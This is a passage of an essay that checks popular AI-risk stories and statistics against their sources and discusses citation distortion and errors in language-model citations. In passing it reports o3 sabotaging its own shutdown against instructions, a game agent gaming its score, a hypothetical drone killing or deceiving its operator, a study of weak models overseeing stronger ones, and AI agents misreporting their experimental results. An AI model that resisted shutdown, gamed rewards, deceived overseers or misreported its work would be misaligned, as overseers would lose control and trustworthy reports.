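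Anyone forecasting catastrophe also has to estimate how much harm a slightly wrong goal would do. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so a powerful AI with a small error in its values could produce a future worth almost nothing. Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, warns in an essay that readers easily conclude that any goal under extreme optimisation has to be exactly right. He says the reasoning is not "any kind of airtight argument" for this. He also points out that people's values differ, so the same reasoning might make most humans as bad as paperclip maximisers by one another's standards. A supporter could accept that conclusion, or could look for a reason why small differences between people are tolerable and ask whether it also applies to AI. Either way, the harm from a slightly wrong goal depends, as with any other proxy, on what the error leads to under extreme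 optimisation.

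## Which often-repeated stories and numbers lack support in their sources?

Writers often tell a story or quote a number to show that AI systems actually go wrong. Several of the most popular stories and numbers are not adequately documented. They could still be true, since an event can happen without leaving a record. Others have a source, but people misdescribe it or leave out something important.

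### Tanks and weather

In an often-repeated story, the US Army trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network classified all the researchers' photographs correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. It had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny days.

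The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many versions of the tank story that differ in the decade, the army, the number of photographs and the weather. The tanks are in sunshine in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, but under cloud in Yudkowsky's 2008 version. The earliest telling that Gwern could date is in a BBC documentary series from November 1991. jefftk, in *Detecting Tanks*, thought the study behind a widely used set of images might be the origin of the story, but dropped the idea because the story was already in print by 1992.

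The Dreyfus brothers called the story a "legend" in their article. Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book the same year in nearly the same words, but he left out "legend" and so presented the story as fact. Yudkowsky was more careful, writing that he had never tracked down a source and that the parable might or might not be fact.

The story may have begun as a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky by email that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles where someone described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin had said at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anybody checked. A team at Philco-Ford did build a tank recogniser for aerial photographs in 1962–63, and one of its members, Laveen Kanal, recalled that it worked well enough for the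 Army to classify the final reports. Gwern suggests that Fredkin was asking about this project, that people turned his question into a statement as they repeated it, and that secrecy kept the team from answering.

If so, brightness is a poor explanation of the team's results, because their method compared each point in a picture with its neighbours. Suppose a point has a brightness of 60 and its four neighbours have 50 each. Four times 60, minus the neighbours' total of 200, is 40. On a brighter day every value might rise by 30, but four times 90, minus the neighbours' new total of 320, is still 40. Shadows would still show up, so the method doesn't rule out every clue about the weather. Gwern overstates the case at first, writing that the project "could not" have had the problem, but later says only that it is "not clear" that it could. The failure in the story is undocumented, and the link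 between Fredkin's question and Kanal's project is a good guess.

There are real examples of the same mistake. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Gwern quotes, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the trained system identified the classes by the bubbles instead of the insects. The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level because the coin had always been there in training, is another good substitute.

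Stories offered as replacements for unsupported ones also need checking. One popular example is a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its makers trained it badly on purpose to find out whether people would notice, but a 2017 article presented the flaw as an accident. Gwern's own list of better stories includes one about a NASA planning program that proposed killing two-thirds of a Mars crew, and the list gives only a username as the source.

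Gwern also objects that the tank story draws attention to the wrong danger. Better photographs would have fixed the Army's network, but better data can't correct a wrong objective, and a system with a wrong objective does more harm as it becomes more capable. That is a good reason not to use the story to illustrate outer alignment failures. A lecturer can still use it to teach data collection, as long as they call it a legend.

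### Cobras, nails and rats

People often illustrate Goodhart's law with the cobras of colonial Delhi, although Goodhart was writing about money. In the full version of the story, the British pay a reward for dead cobras and people breed cobras to collect it. When the British stop paying, the breeders release their cobras, leaving Delhi with more than before. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, finds little evidence for the story and credits the name "cobra effect" to a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) had already called the story apocryphal.

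The snake bounties in colonial India were real. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, draws on a search of newspapers and government archives. In 1872 the government of Madras began to pay two annas, or threepence, for each venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 the following March, which cost £5,313 for the month. In May 1873 the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. The rise could mean that word had spread or that people were cheating, and the totals don't show which.

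The earliest record the group found of the breeding story is a newspaper report from September 1873. It mentions an allegation that some people bred cobras for the reward, but immediately adds that there seemed to be no limit to the number of wild snakes they could catch. The report is about Madras, not Delhi, and does not mention anyone releasing snakes.

Officials soon began to act on the rumour. In 1877 the government of Bombay decided against higher rewards because they would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, though it cited no case of anyone breeding them. Ten years later it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary called the idea "highly improbable" and said that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He thought the rumour came from people who found snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous.

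Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official, wrote in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes "would never pay". The Friends of Snakes Society finds him especially credible because he supported the rewards, but that support gave him a motive to dismiss objections to them, so his testimony should count for less. The naturalists are better witnesses. Large cobra farms are unlikely if nobody could get cobras to breed, but a missing record doesn't show that no one tried. The breeding, the Delhi setting and the release are all undocumented. Fayrer did document a different kind of cheating, in which officials running earlier wildlife bounties falsified records or paid inflated claims.

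The story of the Soviet nail factory is a joke that people now tell as history. When planners set the factory's target by number, it makes thousands of useless tiny nails, and when they switch to weight, it makes one enormous nail. The giant nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*. The event is undocumented, and nobody has named the factory, but the problem was real. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured their output in tonnes.

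The best-documented case of a failed bounty is Hanoi in 1902, which the historian Michael Vann found in French colonial archives. The authorities feared plague and paid residents for killing rats, but asked for only the tail as proof. Officials then noticed live rats without tails, which could still breed, and health inspectors found people raising rats on the edge of the city. The tail was a proxy for a dead rat, and paying for tails made it an unreliable one. Hanoi can replace Delhi in any argument that incentives may backfire, though neither case could show that they always do.

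### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes forbade a strike. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

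The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, an early and detailed record of this story, introduced it as "one simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". People who described it as a simulation were therefore repeating their source accurately.

The source was wrong, and the society added a correction on 2 June. PolitiFact's fact-check *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) reported that Hamilton now said he "misspoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he still considered the outcome plausible. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said his remarks had been "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’*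 (2023). That defence is strange, because the context makes his claim more definite and an anecdote is normally about something that happened. Stefanek was clearer in Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), where she called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation".

The only evidence for the story was Hamilton's word, which he withdrew. Although the Air Force had an interest in denying the story, it is reasonable to conclude that the event did not happen. A copy of the society's post on the reading site Readwise still has the uncorrected wording.

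As a thought experiment, the story omits whether the drone needs approval for each strike, which determines whether it gains by killing its operator. Suppose each missile site is worth 10 points and the operator forbids four strikes in ten. An obedient drone scores 60 points from ten sites. Killing the operator raises its score to 100 if it may fire whenever nobody objects, but lowers it to zero if every strike needs explicit approval. Designers could remove this incentive by requiring approval, although the drone might then gain by deceiving the operator about its targets.

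Real systems have done less dramatic things for similar reasons. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, and the program circled, hitting targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. OpenAI's o3 came closer to Hamilton's story when it sabotaged its own shutdown against instructions.

### Three in a million

During the Second World War, physicists building the atomic bomb considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. In the popular account, they calculated the risk as three in a million and went ahead. People who write about AI like this example because it seems to show scientists working out the chance of ending the world before taking that risk.

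The number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck reported that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance was less than three in a million. Three in a million was therefore his limit, and Buck wrote that the scientists' estimate was lower. Nautilus doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the theory group at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and said, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

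The physicists' report contains no such probability. In it, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller asked whether nitrogen nuclei in hot air could fuse fast enough to keep the air hot. Hot air radiates energy, and if it loses more than the reactions supply, it cools and the reactions stop. The physicists chose the most dangerous assumption wherever measurements were missing, and still found that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Discover dates the report to 1946, the year after the first test, so Compton could have relied on the earlier calculations behind it but not on the report.

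Bethe's correction is also a little too strong for this text. It concludes that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it calls its own argument complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory, and it recommends more work. Even if physics shows that a fire would go out under certain assumptions, the physicists may have made a mistake. In a Web of Stories interview, a speaker who is apparently Teller describes later work as increasing "our assurance of one in a million" to about one in many trillions. A figure near one in a million may therefore have been an informal measure of confidence. There is no documentation that three in a million was the result of a calculation, and people who call it the estimated risk also misdescribe what Buck wrote.

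Later writers have also changed the number. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, changed it to "one in three million". The Guardian's May 2025 article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* has the same figure in an almost identical sentence, which suggests a citation chain. The paper that article covers, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students, gives a third figure.

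| Where the number appears | Figure | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Buck's article, as Compton's limit | Three in a million | 1 in 333,333 |
| Horgan and the Guardian | One in three million | 1 in 3,000,000 |
| Tegmark and his students | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 33,333 |

The newspaper's figure is therefore 90 times smaller than the one in the paper it was reporting on.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control, and openly calls the story behind the name apocryphal. Its calculations don't use Compton's figure. Tegmark and his students had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games and fitted curves to the results. When the stronger model was 400 rating points ahead (enough in chess to make it a ten-to-one favourite), they estimated that the supervisor would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a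 debate game and 9.4 per cent in a war game. They also worked out how long control would last if it were at risk repeatedly. If the chance of losing it is p on each occasion, and occasions come τ apart, the time until the chance of still having control falls to a half is

τ × log(½) / log(1 − p).

With one occasion a year and p = 0.1, that is about 6.6 years. The wrong exponent in Compton's figure affects none of this.

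The historical comparison is weaker. Tegmark and his students write that Compton's estimate led him to support the test, and they hope for similarly useful estimates for AI. The Los Alamos report would be a better model than Buck's article because it is better documented and anyone can check its assumptions. But the Los Alamos physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost, and nobody has an equally simple test of whether people will keep control of an AI system.

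### Half of AI researchers

In a widely watched talk in March 2023, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct from an inability to control AI. The claim comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses, a rate of 17 per cent.

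Only 162 people answered the survey question behind the claim. It asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, so at least half gave 10 per cent or more. The talk left out disempowerment, so its extinction figure included answers from people who were imagining a future in which humans survive without power. Harris and Raskin included disempowerment in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari that month, but they described the survey as one of over 700 researchers, which gives the impression that all of them answered this question.

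With 162 answers, chance alone could move a result of 50 per cent by about eight percentage points either way. The low response rate is a bigger worry, since people who think a lot about AI risk may have been more or less willing to reply than others. Wording also mattered. AI Impacts asked a different group of 149 people about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, and their median answer was 5 per cent. This question covers everything in the narrower one put to the 162, so its median should be at least as high.

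The popular claim rests on answers from only 162 people, but a larger group in the same survey divided 100 per cent among possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of that group, 48 per cent gave the worst outcome at least 10 per cent. The claim is accurate but incomplete, and critics who dismiss it because of the small sample go too far.

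AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with authors from six conferences. About 15 per cent of those contacted took part, 2,778 people in all. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Writers can make the same point on much better evidence by quoting that range with the words about disempowerment.

Even so, the answers measure researchers' beliefs rather than the risk itself, and the same survey gives reason for caution about their forecasts. Respondents collectively gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but when asked about every *occupation*, they put the date at 2116.

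## How do texts change as they are cited, and why do errors survive correction?

Most people who pass on an unsupported story or number got it from somebody who seemed reliable, as the Guardian may have done with its wrong odds for igniting the atmosphere. Researchers have studied how this happens, mostly in physics and medicine, and their findings help to explain why people quote Good without his proviso and repeat Strathern's sentence without crediting her.

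### Copying a reference

Repeated misprints are good evidence of copying, because two people seldom make the same one independently. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury examined about 4,300 citations of a well-known physics paper from 1973. The volume, page or year was wrong in 196 of them. There were only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times, so 151 of the 196 citations repeated an earlier misprint. If the other 45 were all written by people who had consulted the original, then 23 per cent of the 196 were.

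That figure is too high if some of the 45 made a fresh slip while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each writer finds the paper in someone else's reference list. With probability R the writer consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands. Either way, the writer may add a new misprint. If N citations contain T misprints, D of them distinct, then

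R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D).

This calculation gives 22 per cent for the 1973 paper, and a more exact version gives 17. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* extended the analysis to twelve famous physics papers and concluded that writers copy about 70 to 90 per cent of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

The dispute is over whether copying a reference means not reading the paper. The abstract of the first report gave the finding as "only about 20% of citers read the original", but the evidence concerns only how the references were written. Someone can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from another list. Simkin and Roychowdhury thought this was rare. In the later paper they admitted that the step from copying to not reading "can not be rigorously proved", but they appealed to Occam's razor and kept calling the copiers non-readers. Their 20 per cent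 figure could also be too high, because they counted as a reader anyone who had checked the reference against a trusted source such as a database, and some of those people may never have opened the paper.

Simkin and Roychowdhury had a better answer to critics who said that the same misprint could recur by chance. A typical reference has over fifty likely misprints, so if these were equally probable, each would turn up about four times among the 196 misprints. One turned up 78 times, which by chance would require a probability of about 40 per cent. Some of the errors came from the citation database and not from the writers, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't remove the pattern. Of 88 errors that Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up, 16 were correct in the printed article.

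People who repeat the 20 per cent figure also tend to forget that it describes famous papers. Writers are more likely to come across a little-known paper directly, and the same model implies that about 40 per cent of those who cite a paper with ten citations have consulted it. The founding texts of the AI debate are famous, so the 20 per cent figure is the one that applies to them, if it holds outside physics.

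### Shortening

Writers distort a claim when they take it, along with the reference, from an intermediate source and trim it to fit a sentence. Copying the reference alone does the claim no harm. Suppose each writer is fairly careful and keeps a qualifier with probability 0.9. The chance that it survives n retellings is 0.9ⁿ, which is below half by the seventh and about 35 per cent at the tenth, so most readers at the end of such chains never see the qualifier.

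This simple model leaves out the writers who go back to the source. Let q be the chance that the latest version contains the qualifier, and suppose each new writer uses the source with probability R and the latest version otherwise. The chance for the next version is then

0.9 × [R + (1 − R)q].

If one writer in five uses the source, the qualifier appears in the tenth retelling 66 per cent of the time, and this never falls below 64 per cent however many retellings follow. A few writers can keep a qualifier in circulation indefinitely, provided they read the original for its content and not just to check a page number.

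The model also treats each loss as independent. But if a hundred writers take a claim from one textbook that has dropped the qualifier, none of them can pass it on. Some qualifiers are easier to lose than others, since a writer whose argument works better without a condition has a reason to leave it out. Retellers also add details, such as the released cobras in the Delhi story, and a model of loss can't describe additions.

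Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, compared about 50,000 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair reported the same claim from the same source, and they matched in year and field, but one also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had reported the claim. A program scored how closely each sentence matched the source's claim, from 1 (quite different) to 5 (identical). Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and they tended to score worse when the intermediary had scored badly.

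An effect of 0.06 on a five-point scale is tiny. It may be an underestimate, because citing an intermediary is only a rough sign of relying on it, and because distorted citations can still score well. Chen and colleagues' examples of high fidelity include a sentence, scored 4.147, which says that playing music to a baby before birth "might prevent" autistic traits. The source says only that the two are "associated". A measure that scores this sentence so highly will miss many lost qualifiers, and its scores can't be read as an error rate.

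Their larger data set, of about 13 million sentence pairs, may be more useful here. In it, writers reported claims less faithfully when the source was old, came from another field or was not freely available. For an AI researcher, Goodhart's 1975 paper is an old text from another field, printed in a central bank's conference volumes.

A five-sentence letter to the New England Journal of Medicine shows how much damage it can do to shorten a claim when citing it. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick reported on the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found only four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, about one for every 3,000 people treated. They concluded that addiction was rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction". The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for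 months.

Leung, Macdonald, Stanbrook and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 later citations of the letter, and two reviewers independently classified each one. In 439 (72.2 per cent), the writers used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. In 491 (80.8 per cent), they did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. Eleven other letters printed in the same journal at about the same time had a median of 11 citations.

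Lack of time can't explain this, since the whole letter takes a minute to read. Becker called it "flawed" in a BMJ editorial, and the letter did give almost no detail about its methods. But it stated its limits plainly, and the people who cited it left them out.

Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis. That is plausible, but a citation count can't show it. Citations rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin was introduced in 1995, and in 2007 its manufacturer pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. The letter may have helped a sales campaign that would have found other support without it.

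### Famous names and second-hand sources

The sociologist Robert Merton used the name "Matthew effect", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, for the tendency of success in science to bring more success. Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that Mark and Luke have similar verses, and joke that hundreds of people have repeated the name without reading the Bible. They think the effect comes from copying, because a paper that is already in many reference lists is easier to find, so more people copy it into theirs. In another of their models, a scientist picks three papers at random, cites them and copies a quarter of their references, and this is enough to reproduce the real distribution of citations.

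This explains how a paper can become famous without being better than its rivals. The evidence that credit moves from obscure writers to famous ones is separate and consists of individual cases, such as Strathern's sentence being attributed to Goodhart. The two processes would reinforce each other, since each writer who credits the famous person gives later writers another wrong reference to copy.

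Writers also cite a summary as if it were the original. The sociologists Cole and Cole quoted a passage from a book by Ortega and introduced three distortions. Hoerman and Nowicke, whose work Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, found seven papers that cited the Coles and also quoted the passage. Six of them repeated all three distortions but presented the words as Ortega's. Simkin and Roychowdhury note that six in seven is 86 per cent, which agrees with their own estimate of copying. The agreement means little, because seven papers are very few and their writers all had a particular reason to know the distorted version.

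When nobody checks the source behind a summary, a claim can circulate without evidence. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence. They found the figure 37 times in the popular media and in 76 academic articles, which had been cited 4,125 times in total. Some writers had changed the number or its context.

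*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* examines claims about irrigation's share of the world's food and water more systematically. Its citation network for the water claim contains 2,926 documents. The researchers followed every chain of citations to its end, then checked whether the last document made the claim and, if so, whether it cited anything for it. Anyone who suspects that a number about AI is folklore could do the same on a smaller scale.

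### Choosing the supportive papers

A writer can quote sources accurately and still mislead readers by leaving out those that disagree. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations connecting them.

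Of the ten most important papers that reported data, four supported the claim and six refuted or weakened it. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten. Three of the six neglected papers came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. Two others came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers, so the neglect had more to do with the results than with who obtained them.

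The claim spread mostly through reviews. Four reviews by one research group were part of 95 per cent of the citation chains supporting it. Greenberg counted 220,553 of these chains, but the number of chains can grow much faster than the number of citations. If a review cites four experiments and fifty later papers cite only the review, those 54 citations create 200 chains linking later papers to experiments, without any new data.

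Some claims also became more certain as they were cited. One early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it as stating outright that the deposits come first. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation, and Hubert Dreyfus did much the same to the tank story when he left out the word "legend". In other cases writers reversed a finding. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

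Greenberg did not test experimentally whether the claim is true, and a true claim can have a badly skewed literature. He also studied only one belief, which he chose himself. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in 51 studies of an operation to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs, where an article questioning the operation received only two citations. Its authors are not neutral, since they are sceptical of the operation and call the other side's habits a "feeding frenzy", but an opponent can easily check their count.

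### How common are quotation errors?

The best overall figures come from medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources. They count any claim supported by a reference as a quotation, even if it isn't word for word. They estimate that 16.9 per cent were wrong in some way and 8.0 per cent were seriously wrong. In one serious case, a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a minor one, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became 42 patients.

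The rate has not improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s. Ten years before their newer review, Baethge and Jergas reported a higher rate of 25.4 per cent in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, but most of the difference comes from a change in counting. Writers often cite one reference several times, and the newer review adjusts for this where a study counted only references. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the older set of 28 studies in the new way, they got 17.0 per cent.

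Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for papers about AI, and the medical rates cannot be assumed to apply to them. Even within medicine, the review's prediction interval for a further study runs from 5 to 46 per cent. Medicine is probably not unusual, since Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 study which found that about 19 per cent of 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the source. But AI researchers publish much of their work as conference papers and preprints, and people who argue about AI risk also cite blog posts, interviews and old mailing-list messages, whereas Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of quotations on the web.

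The average error rate for ordinary references is also a poor guide to famous ones, because a quotation error in an obscure paper may never spread, while a folklore version is the same error repeated many times.

### Why corrections fail

Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, tested whether an error dies out after somebody publishes a good refutation. They studied citations about the Hawthorne effect, the supposed tendency of people to change their behaviour because they know that someone is studying them. The effect is named after experiments at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, but critics have argued for decades that the experiments do not show it.

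Letrud and Hernes chose three articles that criticised the effect. Franke and Kaul reanalysed the factory's data in 1978 and endorsed earlier criticism of the effect. Jones searched part of the data in 1992 and found "slender or no evidence" of the effect. Wickström and Bendix argued in 2000 that the term was too vague to be useful. Letrud and Hernes then read 613 articles that cited one of the three and recorded whether each treated the effect as real.

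| Critical article | Citing articles read | Treated the effect as real | Neutral | Rejected it | Cited the critics as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul | 277 | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
| Jones | 140 | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix | 196 | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |
| All three | 613 | 468 | 105 | 40 | 404 |

About two-thirds of the citing articles therefore used a critical article as support for the Hawthorne effect. Letrud and Hernes suspect that most of these writers had not read the critical article or had misunderstood it. The titles may have contributed, because Jones's title and Wickström and Bendix's title are both questions, and a writer looking for something to cite on the effect could easily miss that the answer was no.

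Most of the articles in the "cited as support" column only mentioned the critics while discussing how to avoid the effect in a study. That implies the effect exists, but it is a weaker claim than saying the critics had proved it. Readers whom the critics convinced would usually just stop mentioning the effect, and Letrud and Hernes admit that these readers may be the majority. Their suggestion that the critiques may have increased the number of papers affirming the effect therefore goes beyond their data. Most of the writers who affirmed it would probably have mentioned it anyway and cited somebody else.

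Errors survive correction in good part because people who still believe a claim keep using it and need something to cite, while people convinced by the correction have no reason to write about it. The published record can therefore make belief in the claim look more common in the profession than it is, and it misleads newcomers, who learn from what others have written. According to *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Robert Rosenthal's work on how experimenters' expectations bias their results is still cited more often and remembered better than a severe critique of its methods.

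Another common explanation, that repeating a myth to deny it makes people believe it more, has weaker support. Early experiments seemed to show this, but *COVID-19 myth-busting* reports that later researchers struggled to reproduce the effect, and that some found advantages in restating the myth. These experiments tested ordinary readers, not scholars choosing references, but they suggest that a writer can safely quote a folklore version when correcting it.

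Some corrections should fail because they contain errors themselves, like the note that accompanied the renaming of the paperclip maximizer. Errors do sometimes fade, though. Leung and colleagues found that writers became much less likely to cite the 1980 letter approvingly in the years before 2017. By then more than 183,000 Americans had died from prescription opioids, and those deaths may have persuaded more doctors than any correction did.

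### What language models add

Many people now learn what a text says from a chatbot's summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals did, even when asked to be accurate. Three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. People also drop qualifiers when they retell a claim, but a single model can repeat the error for millions of readers. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

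According to the paper's abstract, the models' summaries were nearly five times more likely than people's to contain broad generalisations, with an odds ratio of 4.85. But an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. Suppose people overgeneralise in 20 per cent of summaries. Their odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplying by 4.85 gives about 1.21, which is a probability of 55 per cent. The models would be 2.7 times as likely to overgeneralise, which is still bad, but people will quote the "five times" figure.

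Other researchers have passed text from model to model, as in the game of telephone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues found in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) that texts drifted towards particular levels of positivity, difficulty and length, depending on the model and its instructions. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated a text back and forth between languages, and longer chains lost more information. Models passed on rumours very faithfully in another experiment, a result that *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) attributes to an instruction to be as accurate as possible.

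That instruction did not prevent overgeneralising in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. The two results may be compatible, because *The PIMMUR Principles* measures how similar versions are in overall meaning. Good's sentence about the last invention would probably score as very similar with and without its proviso.

Models also invent references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, and found nearly 300 with at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist (295 of 17,842, or 1.65 per cent, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026)). Half of these were from the most recent conference. According to *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), Russinovich and colleagues found that roughly one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning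 conference, and USENIX Security had at least *two* references that were probably invented. The two rates don't show a trend, because the conferences differ and Russinovich and colleagues relied on an automated check, whereas Sakai and colleagues confirmed candidates by hand.

Folklore more often relies on a real reference than on an invented one, which is easy to expose because nobody can find the work. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 references to real papers that three models had given in answers to biomedical questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4 per cent of cases, partly supported it in 46.7 per cent, and was the wrong paper in the remaining 15.9 per cent. The judge was a model that read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in the papers. A second model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6 per cent. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found a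 similar pattern in papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were real results that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, run or measure.

Baethge and Jergas suggest that editors and reviewers could use AI to check references, but warn that it may also spread existing errors. Earlier models were unreliable at checking references. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes a 2024 test in which models classified sources as fully, partly or not at all supporting the claims attached to them. The models were right between 49.6 and 70.0 per cent of the time, and giving them more of the source did not always improve their accuracy.

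## What have the folklore versions cost the debate about AI risk?

Folklore versions can damage the debate about AI risk in four ways. Critics may refute a claim that no serious writer holds, advocates may cite a text for support it doesn't give, the two sides may argue about different claims without noticing, and researchers may spend years on the wrong question. A *substitution test*, which puts the source's wording back into a later argument, as with Good's proviso, can reveal this damage.

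### Pinker's two objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker made two well-known objections to AI risk in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage that Popular Science adapted as *We're told to fear robots*. His first objection is to the idea that a very clever machine would want power. He says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He argues that people like to dominate their rivals because natural selection made them that way, but engineers could design a machine that thinks like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

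Pinker's objection to the power-hungry robot doesn't refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, most of which Pinker has just stated himself. Bostrom expects many machines to seek power because it would be useful to them, which requires no lust for domination. Pinker was therefore refuting a claim that the main texts don't make. But he was also answering a popular fear, which he notes people usually illustrate with stills from the *Terminator* films.

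His second objection is about machines that follow orders too literally, such as one that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, or one that turns everything into paperclips. Pinker calls such stories "self-refuting". He says they need people who can build an all-powerful machine but are "so moronic" that they hand it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but is too "imbecilic" to understand an order. He says that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. He repeated these arguments almost word for word in the essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

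Serious writers do tell stories of this kind. The cancer-curing machine that Thorstad described to GPT-4o comes from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, where it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test treatments. It does this because it has found the fastest way to do what it was built to do, not because it has misunderstood anything. Bostrom's 2003 machine may also know what its programmers meant and have no reason to care, since their mistake was in the goals they gave it. In the same paper, Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, so he assumed the ability that Pinker says these stories overlook. The half of the objection that calls the machine imbecilic therefore doesn't hold against the source text.

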